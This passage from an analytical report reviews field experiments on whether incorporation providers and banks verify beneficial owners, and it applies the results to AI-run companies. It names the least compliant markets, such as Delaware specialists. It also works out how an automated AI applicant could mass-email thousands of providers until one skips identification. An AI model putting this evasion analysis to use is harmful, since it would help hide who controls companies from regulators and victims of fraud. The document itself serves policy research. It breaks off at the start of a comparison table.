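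### Where the provider is based

The provider's location mattered more than most changes to the wording of the request. In offshore centres (called tax havens in the studies), a customer had to approach more than 25 providers on average to get one offer of an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in OECD countries.

The first report gives an even lower OECD figure, 7.8. That figure comes from the international sample, which includes 63 American firms. Adding the large American sample, in which most firms never replied, raises it to roughly 10, which probably explains the discrepancy.

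Offshore providers demanded certified documents more often than providers elsewhere, despite offshore centres' reputation for asking no questions. In the 2017 data, 36.5% of approaches to offshore providers led to such a demand, compared with 13.3% in the OECD and 9.6% in developing countries. Offshore providers were also the most likely to reply, so ignoring emails does not explain their good record.

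Providers in developing countries left 55.5% of approaches unanswered, compared with 46.6% in the OECD. Among those that replied, 55.6% fell short of full compliance, slightly more than the OECD's 51.2%. They made fewer offers that required no identification, but they more often accepted an uncertified copy. This may be why the 2015 article says only that poor countries "sometimes prove more compliant" than rich ones. The first report argues from the Dodgy Shopping Counts that compliance can't be very expensive, since poor countries manage it better than rich ones. That argument is weaker if poor countries' advantage comes partly from unanswered emails.

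Individual countries varied even more. In eight of those that received at least 25 approaches, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Denmark, no provider offered an anonymous company. A clean record means less where there were few approaches, because 25 approaches to average providers would produce no anonymous offer about one time in nine. Document requirements also differed among the eight, with Cayman providers usually demanding certified documents and Danish ones often accepting a plain copy. Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States were near the bottom of the ranking.

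### The American figures

The researchers made 2,996 approaches to American providers. In 2,336 cases, or 78%, nobody replied. The 660 replies break down as follows:

- 324 refusals (49% of replies)
- 274 offers with no identification required (42%)
- 62 offers that required some identification, certified or not (9%)

Dividing 2,996 by 274 gives the United States a Dodgy Shopping Count of 10.9, only slightly worse than the 11.6 for the whole study. That count includes inquiries that got no reply, so it hides how American providers behaved once they were interested. Of the 336 replies that offered a company, 274, or 82%, asked for no identification. Among all replies, the share that required none was 42% in the United States and about 16% in the rest of the world.

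American law firms replied to only 16.6% of approaches, while specialist incorporation services replied to 55.5% and were especially unlikely to ask for documents. According to the first report, it was easier to get an anonymous company from these services than from providers in any country except Kenya. Providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, the states where providers are most likely to sell to foreigners, were among the worst.

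Joan Pritchard would therefore have a better chance writing to specialists in Delaware than to law firms. A national average understates her chances, because a customer who knows the market doesn't pick providers at random.

### Why offshore providers ask

The leading explanation is supervision. Offshore centres had faced the most outside pressure. Allred and colleagues point out that these centres have little international power and depend heavily on selling companies, so being blacklisted by the FATF could hurt them badly. The United States faced no comparable pressure and did not license its providers. The remedy, according to the first report, is to license providers, legally require them to collect proof of identity, audit them to check that they do, and penalise those that don't. The report adds that in several countries that regulated providers, they almost always asked for documents.

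Experience with foreign customers evidently doesn't lead a provider to ask for a passport if nothing else requires one. American incorporation services are specialists, like offshore providers, yet they did worse than American law firms. So specialization alone doesn't seem to explain why offshore providers comply, even though they sell to foreigners every day and have a passport request ready to send, while a small-town lawyer does not.

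In the 2017 analysis, which compares providers by type of country, offshore providers also reacted to reminders that did not move others, though not always as intended. When the consultant mentioned penalties, the share of offshore approaches that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 39.8% to 23.6%, and the share that got no reply rose from 34.8% to 45.3%. Allred and colleagues think that careful firms stopped answering him. When he appealed to good behaviour, refusals rose from 5.7% to 14.5%. The fall in demands for certified documents and the rise in refusals both remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the groups were small, and the rise in refusals rests on about a dozen refusals in 83 approaches. In the OECD none of the three reminders had a significant effect. This fits the idea that a reference to the rules means more to a provider that already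 deals with a supervisor, as does the survey's finding that firms in offshore centres were more likely than others to know the standards.

### Laws in 61 jurisdictions

The 2022 comparison by Findley and colleagues allows a rough check on whether stricter laws go with better behaviour. Its dataset of laws, Regulation of Illicit Financial Flows, tracks up to 21 features, such as whether a country permits bearer shares, requires banks to report suspicious transactions or registers beneficial owners. The researchers combined these features into one score using factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts the main pattern they share. The score describes the law on paper and does not generally measure enforcement.

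They then compared each jurisdiction's legal score for 2010 with its providers' compliance in the first round of emails, leaving out jurisdictions with fewer than ten replies. Providers tended to comply more where the law was stricter, with a correlation of about 0.41 (r² = 0.17). Differences in the legal score therefore account for about 17% of the variation in compliance, and the rest comes from other factors, including chance.

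The correlation of 0.41 seems modest, though the researchers call it relatively strong. Their chart names 22 jurisdictions, and if those are all the data points, the correlation falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Even a stronger correlation would not show that the laws caused the behaviour, since a government worried about its reputation may both pass strict laws and telephone its providers.

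The United States was by far the most important outlier, with providers that did much worse than its laws would predict. British providers also did somewhat worse than their laws would predict, particularly compared with those in Britain's overseas territories and dependencies. Supervision could explain both gaps, but the dataset can't confirm this because none of its indicators records whether a country licenses or inspects incorporation providers.

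A second comparison gives less support to the idea that supervision works. The FATF grades countries on how well they meet each Recommendation, and Allred and colleagues checked whether the grades predicted what providers did. The grade for the Recommendation on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation, and the grade for extending customer checks to other trades, including providers, explained almost none. The grade did little to distinguish between countries, though, since 114 of the 162 assessed had received the lowest of four marks, and Allred and colleagues describe the grades as assessments of laws on the books.

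### What a new disclosure duty would need

Supervision is the best-supported explanation for compliance, but the evidence comes from comparing countries that differ in many other ways, since nobody has randomly assigned licences or inspections to providers. Informing providers did not improve compliance, and the American incorporation services, which are specialised but unsupervised, complied poorly. Providers in the offshore centres, which had come under the most pressure to regulate, had the best record by a wide margin.

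Licensing is limited because some providers never apply. *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry in the Netherlands* (2021) estimates from networks of companies and directors that unlicensed firms made up 31% of Dutch providers and managed 19% of the companies in the market. Including firms that manage only one or two companies raises the estimates to 38–51% of providers and 23–27% of companies. The method could miss providers that spread their companies over many addresses or use front people as directors. Customers who want to avoid questions have a reason to look for unlicensed providers.

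If a government required providers to record an accountable human for every AI-run firm but only announced the rule in a circular, most providers would carry on as before, judging by these emails. To change what they do, the government would probably need a list of who sells companies, inspectors who check the files for that person's name, and someone to search for sellers who are not on the list.

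## Do banks check more carefully?

Banks have more reason than incorporation providers to check a customer. Governments have required them to do so for decades, examiners read their files, and regulators have fined some of the largest banks billions of dollars. The record of the offshore providers suggests that supervision makes firms ask for identification. If so, banks should ask more often than providers do, and most often when the customer looks risky.

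The team that ran the provider studies tested this by asking about 5,000 banks for a corporate account. Findley and colleagues (2020) described the design and reported the first of three waves of emails. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) analysed all three waves in *Behavioral Institutionalism*. The final article, *Banking bad?*, appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2025.

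### A dozen real companies

A customer who lies to a bank in writing may be committing fraud, so the researchers could not pose as invented consultants this time. They formed real companies and described them truthfully. Each company's beneficial owner was one of the three professors, its consultancy covered topics he worked on, and its turnover was research funding. Research assistants wrote to the banks under their own names as the companies' representatives, withholding only the fact that they were writing as part of a study. The team notified FinCEN in March 2018, before the full experiment began.

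The team signaled risk mainly through where it formed each company, because under FATF guidance banks should judge a company partly by its home country. The harmless comparison companies came from Australia and New Zealand, and other companies came from Britain, Delaware and California. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles signaled offshore secrecy. Those from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which ranked 137th and 146th of 180 countries on a 2019 index of perceived corruption, signaled corruption. To signal terrorist financing, the team set up a trust in Pakistan and applied to form a company there. That company was still being formed two years later, and the assistants disclosed this to the banks.

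Each email described a consultancy working in two fields, such as education and feasibility studies. The representative wanted an account in the local currency that could send and receive international transfers, and asked about the cost, the time it would take and the documents the bank would need. The researchers picked the company's turnover at random from three levels: more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. They also had five optional passages, with roughly this content:

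- International standards require banks to obtain documents on the beneficial owner.
- The company wants to follow global standards and keep a good reputation.
- Breaking the global rules may bring penalties.
- The national central bank requires the owner's identity and may punish a failure to obtain it.
- The owner insists on secrecy and refuses to say who he is.

The researchers included or omitted each of the five passages independently, which gives 32 possible combinations, and half of the emails contained none. They had hoped to offer some banks a bonus for skipping the paperwork, as they had with providers, but offering one to a bank is illegal in some countries.

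There is a nearly complete list of banks, but not of providers. SWIFT, which runs the messaging system for international transfers, assigns a code to every bank that uses the system. The team wrote to every head office on the SWIFT list and a random sample of branches three times each, at least three months apart.

### Most banks did not reply

The banks received 15,563 emails and answered 3,532 of them, or 22.7%. Providers had answered just under 40% in both of their rounds.

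As with the providers, the team used a harmless question to estimate how many banks had ignored the real request out of caution. Before the experiment, they asked every bank whether it served international customers and whether a corporate account could later be upgraded to take card payments. About 75% of the banks did not reply. The reply rate for the real request was only a couple of percentage points lower, so few banks are likely to have read it and deliberately ignored it.

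The team also phoned a random sample of 95 banks that had ignored the harmless question. More than three-quarters were unreachable. Some of the rest had no staff who spoke enough English, and one had fired the employee whose address the team had been using. A few, in Papua New Guinea, Switzerland and Austria, said they could not open accounts for foreigners or had to see the customer in person, and insisted that these restrictions were new.

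Findley and colleagues conclude that most of the banks that didn't reply never respond to foreign strangers, so we can learn nothing from them about how the rules work. That is probably right for email. But a bank that ignores such emails may still open an account for a foreigner who walks in or is introduced by a lawyer, and the experiment could not observe how it treats those customers. Approaching a bank by email is not unusual. A US Senate inquiry that the researchers cite documented it across more than 20,000 accounts at a single bank.

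### Whose passport?

The researchers had planned to count a bank as compliant only if it met their strict reading of the FATF's rules. Under that reading, a bank had to ask for certified photo identification of the owner, the director and the person signing for the account, as well as papers proving that the company existed. In the first wave, perhaps one bank in a thousand asked for all of this.

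They then relaxed the standard for compliance. A reply now counted as compliant if the bank asked for either photo identification of the beneficial owner (an ordinary scan was enough) or a visit in person. It counted as non-compliant if the bank offered an account and, even after follow-up questions, had not asked for the owner's identification. The other two outcomes were refusal and no reply.

The first wave of about 5,000 emails brought about 1,000 replies. In 173 of them the bank asked for the owner's identification, in 328 it offered an account without asking, and in the remaining half it refused. Nearly two-thirds of the banks willing to open an account therefore did not ask for the owner's identification, and a customer would have had to write to about 15 banks to find one of them. Findley and colleagues call these results, which cover only a third of the emails, preliminary.

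These figures look worse than those for providers, but they measure something different. A provider counted as non-compliant only if it asked nobody for proof of identity. Lennart Andersson presented himself as the customer, so his passport was the only one to ask for. The banks were approached by a representative who did not own the company. A bank that asked for her passport but not the owner's failed the test, whereas a provider that asked Andersson for a plain scan was partly compliant. About a third of the banks' requests for documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. Some of the 328 banks would presumably have asked for somebody's passport, so the count does not show how many would have opened an account with no identification at all.

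The experiment therefore can't settle whether banks are more careful than providers. It does show that, after decades of supervision, most of the willing banks in the first wave still didn't ask for the owner. A British inspection in 2011, which Findley and colleagues cite, also found that a third of the banks examined had not established who really owned a corporate customer, even where the risk of money laundering was very high.

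The banks' location mattered in the first wave too. Offshore banks answered 30% of the emails, compared with about 18% elsewhere. Banks in OECD countries refused more often than others and asked for the owner's identification less often. Banks in developing countries made the most offers without identification, although providers in developing countries had done no worse on that measure than providers in the OECD.

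### How banks reacted to risk

In their 2020 plan, the researchers predicted how banks would treat each kind of company. The table shows those predictions beside the 2021 working paper's results for all three waves. Each row compares one group of companies with the Australian and New Zealand ones.

| Company's home | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No difference | More silence |
| United States | More silence, refusals and compliance; less non-compliance | More silence |
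| British Virgin Islands, Seychelles | More silence, refusals and compliance; less non-compliance | More silence, less compliance |
| Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh | More silence and refusals; less compliance | More silence |
| Pakistan | More silence and refusals; less compliance and non-compliance | As predicted |

Only the Pakistani trust and company differed from the comparison companies on all four outcomes. Every other group received fewer replies than the comparison companies, even the British ones, which compliance manuals would not single out as risky. Some of the missing replies may therefore have little to do with risk. Each group had only one or two companies per place, so anything unusual about one company would affect its group's result.

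The strangest result is that banks asked offshore companies, from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, fewer questions about who owned them when they should have asked more. After the first wave, the researchers considered two explanations and found neither convincing. Banks might trust offshore centres to have done the checking already, or some banks might deliberately be lenient with secretive customers.

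Of the five optional passages, only the demand for secrecy clearly changed banks' responses, leading to more refusals and fewer offers of either kind. Reminding banks of the standard, their reputation, penalties or the central bank had no significant effect, much as most reminders had failed with providers.

The working paper is inconsistent about compliance. It states that the terrorism signal and the demand for secrecy both reduce compliance, but shortly afterwards that the treatments make no difference. The second statement is probably a leftover, since it appears almost word for word in the 2020 paper, where it described the first wave. Under either statement, banks did not ask for the owner's identification more often when the customer looked dangerous, and those that reacted backed away from the customer.

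A bank is right to back away from the secretive owner, because it should not open an account when it cannot identify the owner. Backing away is less satisfactory for the Pakistani trust, which may have been honest. Under the risk-based approach, the bank would check the trust more closely before deciding.

A company's turnover, whether $500,000 or $30 million, had no significant effect on how it was treated.

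Findley and colleagues softened their description of banks between versions of the study. In 2021 they called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", and journalists took up this harsher reading. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* opens with banks that "continue to turn a blind eye". The abstract of the final article, reproduced in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward", with small effects. The later wording is preferable. It also fits the 2021 results better, since banks did react to the two most alarming signals. In their summary of the article, Findley and colleagues still conclude that the rules do not work, because banks "only marginally differentiated" between customers, if they did so at all.

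### Asking for an account through a provider

Many companies get their bank account through the provider that formed them, so the team sent providers the same kind of request. It had sent about 7,000 by the time of the 2021 paper and roughly 13,300 by October of that year. Under the 2020 plan, half of the customers in these requests already had a company, and half wanted the provider to supply one with the account.

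Providers reacted to risk even less than banks did. The Pakistani customers received fewer replies but otherwise much the same answers. Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh received fewer non-compliant offers. A demand for secrecy led to fewer replies and fewer non-compliant offers, but barely changed the rate of compliance.

Mentioning the international standard significantly reduced non-compliant offers, whereas it had made no difference in the first provider study in 2011–12. Providers may have come to take the standard more seriously. The result could also be due to chance, because testing ten signals on four outcomes meant about 40 comparisons, of which about two would be significant by chance alone.

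Bank accounts seem to have been harder to get without identification than companies. In their 2022 comparison, Findley and colleagues pooled the account requests with the second round's requests for companies alone. They give the pooled rate of non-compliance as 4% in the text and 7.3% in a table, without explaining the difference. The rate for companies alone was 10%, so the rate for account requests must have been roughly 2% or 6%, depending on which pooled figure is correct. Part of the gap arises because more than 70% of the account requests went unanswered. Sharman had noticed the same difficulty a decade earlier.

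### Routines, calculation and bias

Findley and colleagues attribute the banks' behaviour to organisational scripts, which are shared routines that sort incoming cases into a few types and attach a standard response to each. Banks write manuals, checklists and training guides so that the outcome does not depend on which employee opens the email, and many of the replies were visibly based on templates. An employee with one checklist for new corporate accounts will send it to both the Australian company and the Bangladeshi one. The risk-based approach requires a separate judgement about each customer, and checklists are poorly suited to that.

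The researchers compare this account with two others. In the first, banks weigh the fees a customer will bring against the penalties the customer may cause. Individual bankers face a similar trade-off, because they earn bonuses for new business but can lose their jobs over a scandal. A senior banker told the researchers that the usual response to a lapse was to "reach out and throttle an underling". Such a bank should respond to both risk and money, but the bank didn't prefer the $30 million company, as it should have if it were quietly defying regulators for profit.

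That argument has some merit, but the turnover was stated in one unverified line of an unsolicited email. An experienced banker might have discounted it, and the employee who answers general enquiries may gain nothing from a large client. The result shows that banks don't eagerly pursue every stranger who mentions a large sum. It is weaker evidence of how they treat rich customers they already know.

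The second rival explanation comes from behavioural economics, which studies the predictable errors people make when judging risks and rewards. According to the authors' summary, it fits some of the results but would sometimes predict larger effects than they found.

The scripts explanation also has problems. Small, lightly regulated providers responded less to risk than banks did, although the researchers had expected them to respond more because they would depend less on routines. The prediction for banks also changed. In the 2020 plan, banks following scripts would react to a company's home country and ignore most of the wording. By 2021, they were expected to be indifferent to both. Either is possible, since a checklist can include a list of countries to refuse, but an explanation that fits both is hard to test. The British inspectors also found that more than half of the banks had skipped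 required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some bankers excused this by saying that the customers were "very nice", which sounds more like personal discretion than routine.

The experiment randomised customers and not banks' procedures, so it could show that banks treat different customers alike, but not why. The final abstract claims only "suggestive support" for the institutional explanation.

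The team surveyed 116 scholars of international political economy to find out whether they would have expected banks' responses to vary so little. The scholars read descriptions of the different companies and wordings and estimated how often banks would reply, refuse, comply or fail to comply in each case. They predicted many more differences than the experiment found, and much larger ones, so the result was not obvious in advance, at least to academics. The team did not survey regulators, and the FATF officials who complained about tick-box compliance might have made more accurate predictions.

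### Six names from a sanctions list

A company's home country is a fairly subtle signal, but the team also tested an obvious one. *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2022) describes how they requested companies and bank accounts in the names of six Russian officials under American sanctions, changing only the middle initial. The sanctions come from the 2012 Magnitsky Act, named after a Russian lawyer who died in a Moscow prison. The European Union, Britain, Canada and a few other places have similar laws, which forbid firms to do business with the people listed. Every result on the first page of a Google search for any of the six names mentioned Magnitsky's case or the sanctions.

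The team wrote to 6,068 providers and no banks, because approaching a bank under a false name would have been a crime. They ran the first round from November 2019 to December 2020 and repeated it in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Customers with ordinary names from Australia, New Zealand and Britain served as the comparison. In the table, a reply is compliant if the provider wanted photo identification of the owner or a meeting in person.

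| Provider's country, period and customer | Emails | No reply | Refusal | Compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions law, 2019–20, ordinary name | 3,552 | 75.6% | 13.0% | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| Sanctions law, 2019–20, sanctioned name | 236 | 77.5% | 13.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Sanctions law, May 2022, ordinary name | 555 | 68.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Sanctions law, May 2022, sanctioned name | 579 | 84.5% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
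| No such law, 2019–20, ordinary name | 4,684 | 62.8% | 16.6% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| No such law, 2019–20, sanctioned name | 333 | 64.0% | 15.9% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| No such law, May 2022, ordinary name | 322 | 63.0% | 17.4% | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| No such law, May 2022, sanctioned name | 340 | 77.4% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 5.3% |

Before the invasion, emails under a sanctioned official's name did about as well as emails under an unknown Australian's, even in countries where serving the official was illegal. The study sent only 236 emails under sanctioned names in those countries, so it could have missed a moderate effect, such as a halving of the non-compliance rate. It is unlikely to have missed an effect as large as the rise in unanswered emails in 2022.

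After the invasion, the non-response rate for sanctioned names was about 16 percentage points higher than for ordinary names in countries with a sanctions law, and about 14 points higher in countries without one. The laws had not changed. Findley and colleagues conclude that the war had a stronger effect than the law, and that the two together had the strongest effect. The evidence for the combined effect is thin, because after subtracting the small differences from the first round, the gap grew by 14.4 points in countries with a law and 13.2 points in countries without one. The comparison customers were all from Western countries, so the study can't separate a reaction to people on a sanctions list from a reaction to any Russian name in the spring of 2022.

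Some providers ignored the sanctioned officials' emails, but those that replied were no more careful with these officials than with anybody else. In countries with a sanctions law, the 90 replies to sanctioned names in May 2022 were 56% refusals, 23% compliant and 21% non-compliant. For ordinary names the shares were 54%, 23% and 23%.

This was still a real obstacle for the officials. UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) reports that getting an anonymous company took an average of 14 emails in 2020 and twice that by mid-2022. The study's counts, which include requests for accounts, give about 14 and 25. Nielson told the university's news service that emails are cheap to send.

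### The same form for an AI-run firm

These experiments suggest how a bank would treat a company run by software, though none of them included one. Suppose Joan Pritchard has handed Tern Street's daily decisions to an AI system and now wants an account. A bank that handles foreigners and consultancies with a checklist would probably send her the same checklist. Under the American rule, the checklist covers the owners and one person in control, but not what makes the company's decisions. Pritchard would enter her own name for both, and the bank would have no reason to look further.

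She might mention the AI system in her covering email. Most banks would probably take as little notice of this as they did of the passages about penalties and central banks. If banks came to see AI-run firms as dangerous, they would probably respond as they did to the Pakistani trust, ignoring or refusing somewhat more requests without asking more about who is responsible. An owner who disclosed the AI system would then find it harder to get an account than one who didn't.

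If banks do work by routine, a regulator could use that, because employees who can't be relied on to judge which customers are risky may still ask everyone a question printed on the form. With the right question on the form, the bank would ask Pritchard who can overrule or shut down the company's software, whether or not anyone there found her suspicious. Writing the question into law would not be enough. Under international standards, banks were already supposed to identify the beneficial owner, but in the first wave of emails most of the banks willing to open an account did not insist on it.

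## How much protection does a given compliance rate give?

In the first round of the provider study, more than nine emails in ten failed to get an anonymous company. That would stop most customers if each could write only once. But customers can keep writing until a provider agrees, so the protection depends on how many approaches that takes and how many they are willing to make.

### From a rate to a number of emails

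Let p be the chance that a single approach brings a non-compliant offer. A customer then needs an average of 1/p approaches to get one, which is the Dodgy Shopping Count. The chance that n approaches all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one such offer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the first-round tally of Findley and colleagues, p is 0.086, so a customer would need about 12 approaches on average to succeed. A third of customers would still have nothing after 12 emails, but only one in twenty would after 34. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The 4% rate is the lower of the two figures Findley and colleagues give for the second round with account requests included, and the rates by type of customer come from Zimmerman.

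| Case | p | Average approaches | Even chance after | 95% chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain email to American providers | 11.1% | 9 | 6 | 26 |
| First round, all emails | 8.6% | 12 | 8 | 34 |
| Terrorism-risk customer, international sample | 5.4% | 18 | 13 | 54 |
| Second round, lower pooled figure | 4% | 25 | 17 | 74 |
| Hypothetical strict system | 0.07% | 1,440 | 1,000 | 4,320 |

The last row shows that p would have to fall to about 0.0007 to leave a customer with only an even chance of succeeding after 1,000 approaches. The first-round rate was more than 120 times that. Most regulators would count halving p as a great success, but a customer who wants to be 95% sure of succeeding would then need only about twice as many emails, roughly 70 instead of 34.

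Allred and colleagues give a much lower number of approaches, writing that a criminal who shops around would succeed, on average, within four attempts. They count every offer that fell short of full compliance as a success, and 25.5% of approaches in their data led to such an offer. Most of these offers came from providers that asked for an uncertified passport scan, and a company with a scan on file is not quite anonymous. If we count only providers that asked for no photo identification, the rate falls to 8.9% and the average rises to 11 attempts. Even at the 25.5% rate, a criminal who made four attempts would have only about a 69% chance of at least one success.

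A customer also has some control over p, because if he is lying about his identity, he can lie about his nationality too. The relevant p is therefore the highest one he could get with any believable story.

### Gates in a row, firms side by side

Joan Pritchard needs a company and a bank account. Dozens of providers could supply the company and dozens of banks the account, and she needs only one of each. Her chance of passing each stage rises with the number of firms she can try there. Her overall chance is the product of her chances at each stage, so adding another stage lowers it.

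Suppose she is willing to write to 50 firms at each gate. The numbers below are invented, except the 8.6%, which is the first-round rate for providers.

| Arrangement | First gate | Second gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 firms at each gate, each with p = 8.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| 50 firms at each gate, each with p = 4.3% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.0% |
| 50 firms with p = 8.6%, then one office that wrongly passes 5% of applicants and hears each once | 98.9% | 5% | 4.9% |

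If an applicant has to get past two stages and can try 50 firms at each, halving the acceptance rate of all 100 firms still leaves her with a 79% chance. Replacing the second 50 firms with one strict office, and leaving the first 50 as they are, cuts her chance to below 5%. Adding more stages like the first hardly helps, since she would still get through ten in a row 89% of the time, even though each firm turns away more than nine applicants in ten.

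Sharman's small audit covers two real barriers, getting an anonymous company and getting an account for it. Of his 54 providers, 17 offered an anonymous company, but only five could add an account. Needing both raises the average number of approaches per success from about 3 to about 11. That is an improvement, but having to send 11 emails would not have stopped anyone who was serious.

The single strict office works only if it recognises applicants it has already refused and they have no way around it. If Pritchard could return 50 times under new names, with the same 5% chance each time, she would have a 92% chance of getting through. Providers don't meet the second condition, because in many places she can file the papers herself. A registry meets it only for someone who cannot use the registry of another state or country.

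### Customers who do not choose at random

The formula is exact if the customer picks firms at random and each answer is independent of the others. Real customers can do better than random by starting with the specialists in Delaware or Nevada.

The outcomes of the emails may not be independent, which can raise or lower a customer's chance of success. If half of all countries enforced the rule perfectly and p were 17.2% in the other half, the overall rate would still be 8.6%. A customer who spread 34 emails across all of them would still succeed about 95% of the time. One who needed a company from a particular country, perhaps because his business is there, would succeed almost always or never, depending on the country. Strict countries therefore protect themselves against customers who must deal with them, but do little about customers who can go elsewhere.

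If providers warned one another about people they had turned away, each refusal would lower the customer's chances with the next firm, and the formula would understate the protection. It would overstate the protection where a provider sells a company and an account together, because the customer can get both with one successful email.

### Objections to the email tests

These calculations depend on p, which would be too high if providers that offered a company without documents later demanded a passport before filing. Allred and colleagues find it reassuring that none of the 45 providers in Sharman's audit changed its requirements, but only 17 of them had offered anonymity. Zero reversals among 17 providers is statistically compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 16%.

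That much backtracking would raise the average only from 12 approaches to 14. If half of all offers fell through, the average would be 23. The average could also be too high, because the fictitious consultants stopped writing once they knew what a provider required, and a real customer might have talked some providers out of their demands. Offers probably fall through more often at banks, where the employee who answers an enquiry is often not the one who approves the account.

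Providers that don't reply are harder to classify. In their 2022 comparison, Findley and colleagues distinguish "soft-screeners", who ignore risky-looking customers, from "never-responders", who ignore all foreign customers. The harmless follow-up questions and the phone checks of silent banks point mostly to never-responders, but some of the silence was screening. Among offshore providers, the share that did not reply ranged from 23% to 45% depending on the email's randomly assigned wording.

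Counting unanswered emails as successes makes the gatekeepers look more compliant than they are. But the 8.6% figure is about right as a measure of a customer's work, because an email to a dead address takes as long to send as any other.

The sample also misses providers that rely on private referrals. Allred and colleagues, like Sharman before them, expect such firms to be less careful than visible ones, which would mean that the measured compliance rate overstates the protection. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and some of the hidden firms may be careful law practices that take only clients they know. The omission matters little for a stranger using a search engine, who will find much the same firms as the researchers did. The emails were also all in English. Providers that could not read them, or did not care to, would have added to the non-responses, so a customer who writes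 in the local language may well have more success than the figures indicate.

Of the main objections, only the gap between offering an anonymous company and delivering one clearly makes such companies look easier to get than they are. Any plausible correction for this gap is small compared with the hundredfold change that would make shopping around impractical.

### What firms say when researchers ask openly

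A survey would have been simpler than disguised emails and would not have deceived the providers. Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017) tried both methods on the same providers in *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*. They sent the disguised emails first, then a survey with similar variations in wording, which said it was for research and asked for consent.

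The two methods gave different results, which is consistent with two well-known biases in surveys. Selection bias can arise because firms choose whether to take part, and careless ones may prefer not to. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that sounds proper, and providers who have agreed to join a study of corporate transparency know which answer that is. Both biases would tend to make p look lower than it is.

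According to Allred and colleagues, the FATF's official country assessments of that period drew on questionnaires, on-site inspections and discussions among governments, and none of these shows how a provider behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. The disguised emails do show this, but only for strangers who write without an introduction.

### The ethics of deceiving firms

That realism meant that thousands of people answered customers who did not exist, without having agreed to take part. In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato asked members of the public and scholars to judge two hypothetical experiments whose details varied at random. Both groups reacted badly to deception and to the absence of consent, especially where the purpose of the research was morally ambiguous. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather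 not be in a typical field experiment without their consent.

Economists also object that deception can harm other researchers. Jamison and Karlan's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* explains that experimental economists forbid deception to protect a public good, participants' trust that researchers are telling them the truth. Psychologists have no such rule. The World Bank blog post *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)* argues that the rule matters even more in field experiments, because the subjects may be institutions such as clinics or charities, which remember being deceived for a long time.

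A provider that learns about fake consultants may stop answering foreigners, which would hurt honest customers and spoil the next study. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale. The share of emails without a reply barely rose between the two rounds despite years of publicity, although the two lists of firms differed. A provider that suspects a test might also start asking for passports, which would be an improvement in this trade.

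Findley and colleagues defend their use of deception by naming four conditions for it: a low burden, no physical or emotional pain for the subjects, no other way to do the research, and significant benefits. Allred and colleagues trace these to the Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of principles for research on human subjects. They estimate that a provider spent five to ten minutes on the enquiries, often pasting in standard text. The project's first report gave a somewhat lower estimate. At ten minutes each, the first round's 2,781 replies would have taken providers about 460 hours. The survey comparison supports the claim that no honest method would have worked as well. The benefits are harder to judge, because the findings were new and alarming but the second round showed no improvement in what providers do.

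In their summary of the bank study, Findley and colleagues also defend "studying up", which means using research to hold rich and powerful actors to account. This argument suits a multinational bank better than a provider like Cyndy Jackson, the 77-year-old who relied on trust and gut instinct. It also fits poorly with the provider study's anonymity, which meant that any accountability fell on countries and the trade as a whole.

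The defence seems adequate for the provider emails. Each firm lost a few minutes, and an honest survey would have given a less reliable answer to a question that matters to victims of fraud and corruption. The defence would be weaker for a test that took hours of a firm's time or exposed its employees to punishment.

### When approaches cost almost nothing

Refusals deter people by making an anonymous company take more work to get. If each approach takes ten minutes, including reminders and follow-up questions, then at p = 0.086 a customer would spend about two hours writing on average, and would need to allow nearly six hours for a 95% chance of success. At p = 0.0007 the average is 240 hours, or six working weeks, and most people would give up.

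Software lowers the cost of each approach. The expected cost of an offer is the cost of one approach divided by p, so if approaches become a hundred times cheaper, p must fall to a hundredth of its old value to deter the applicant as much as before. The first provider study kept 25 assistants busy, on and off, for about two years. An AI system could draft the same messages, read the answers and send the reminders in parallel, and AI agents have already applied for accounts. If each approach cost five cents, an offer would cost only about $72 on average, even under the strict system in the table's last row.

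An automated applicant would have no reason to stop at 1,000 emails either. If it wrote to 6,000 providers, roughly as many as the researchers' second search found, it would get at least one non-compliant offer about 98% of the time at p = 0.0007.

This is inference from the arithmetic, since none of these experiments used an automated applicant. Providers might recognise mass-produced enquiries, or respond to a flood of them by ignoring all strangers, which would lower p but also shut out honest customers. Stricter document checks at most providers would give limited protection, because the software can drop any provider that asks for a passport and keep trying until it finds one that doesn't. Refusals would be effective again if applicants had to pay a fee for every application, whatever the outcome, or if all applications had to go through one office that kept a record of those it had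 refused.

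## Do ownership registries show who is in control?

A customer refused by one incorporation provider can try another, but every company formed in England goes on the same register, at Companies House. Within one country, a registry is therefore nearly impossible to avoid by switching providers. Over the past decade, many governments have tried to take advantage of this by requiring companies to declare their beneficial owners.

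In a KYC check, a bank or provider questions its own customer, while an ownership registry stores what a company tells the state about who owns or controls it. An investigator who has only the name Tern Street Supplies LLC knows to look in the registry, without first finding out which bank or provider the company uses. But the registry doesn't record the company's payments, and the company might file only once a year. An entry's usefulness depends on whether anyone verifies it, who is allowed to read it and what the penalty is for a false one. The American, British and European systems differ on most of these points.

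| December 2026 | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
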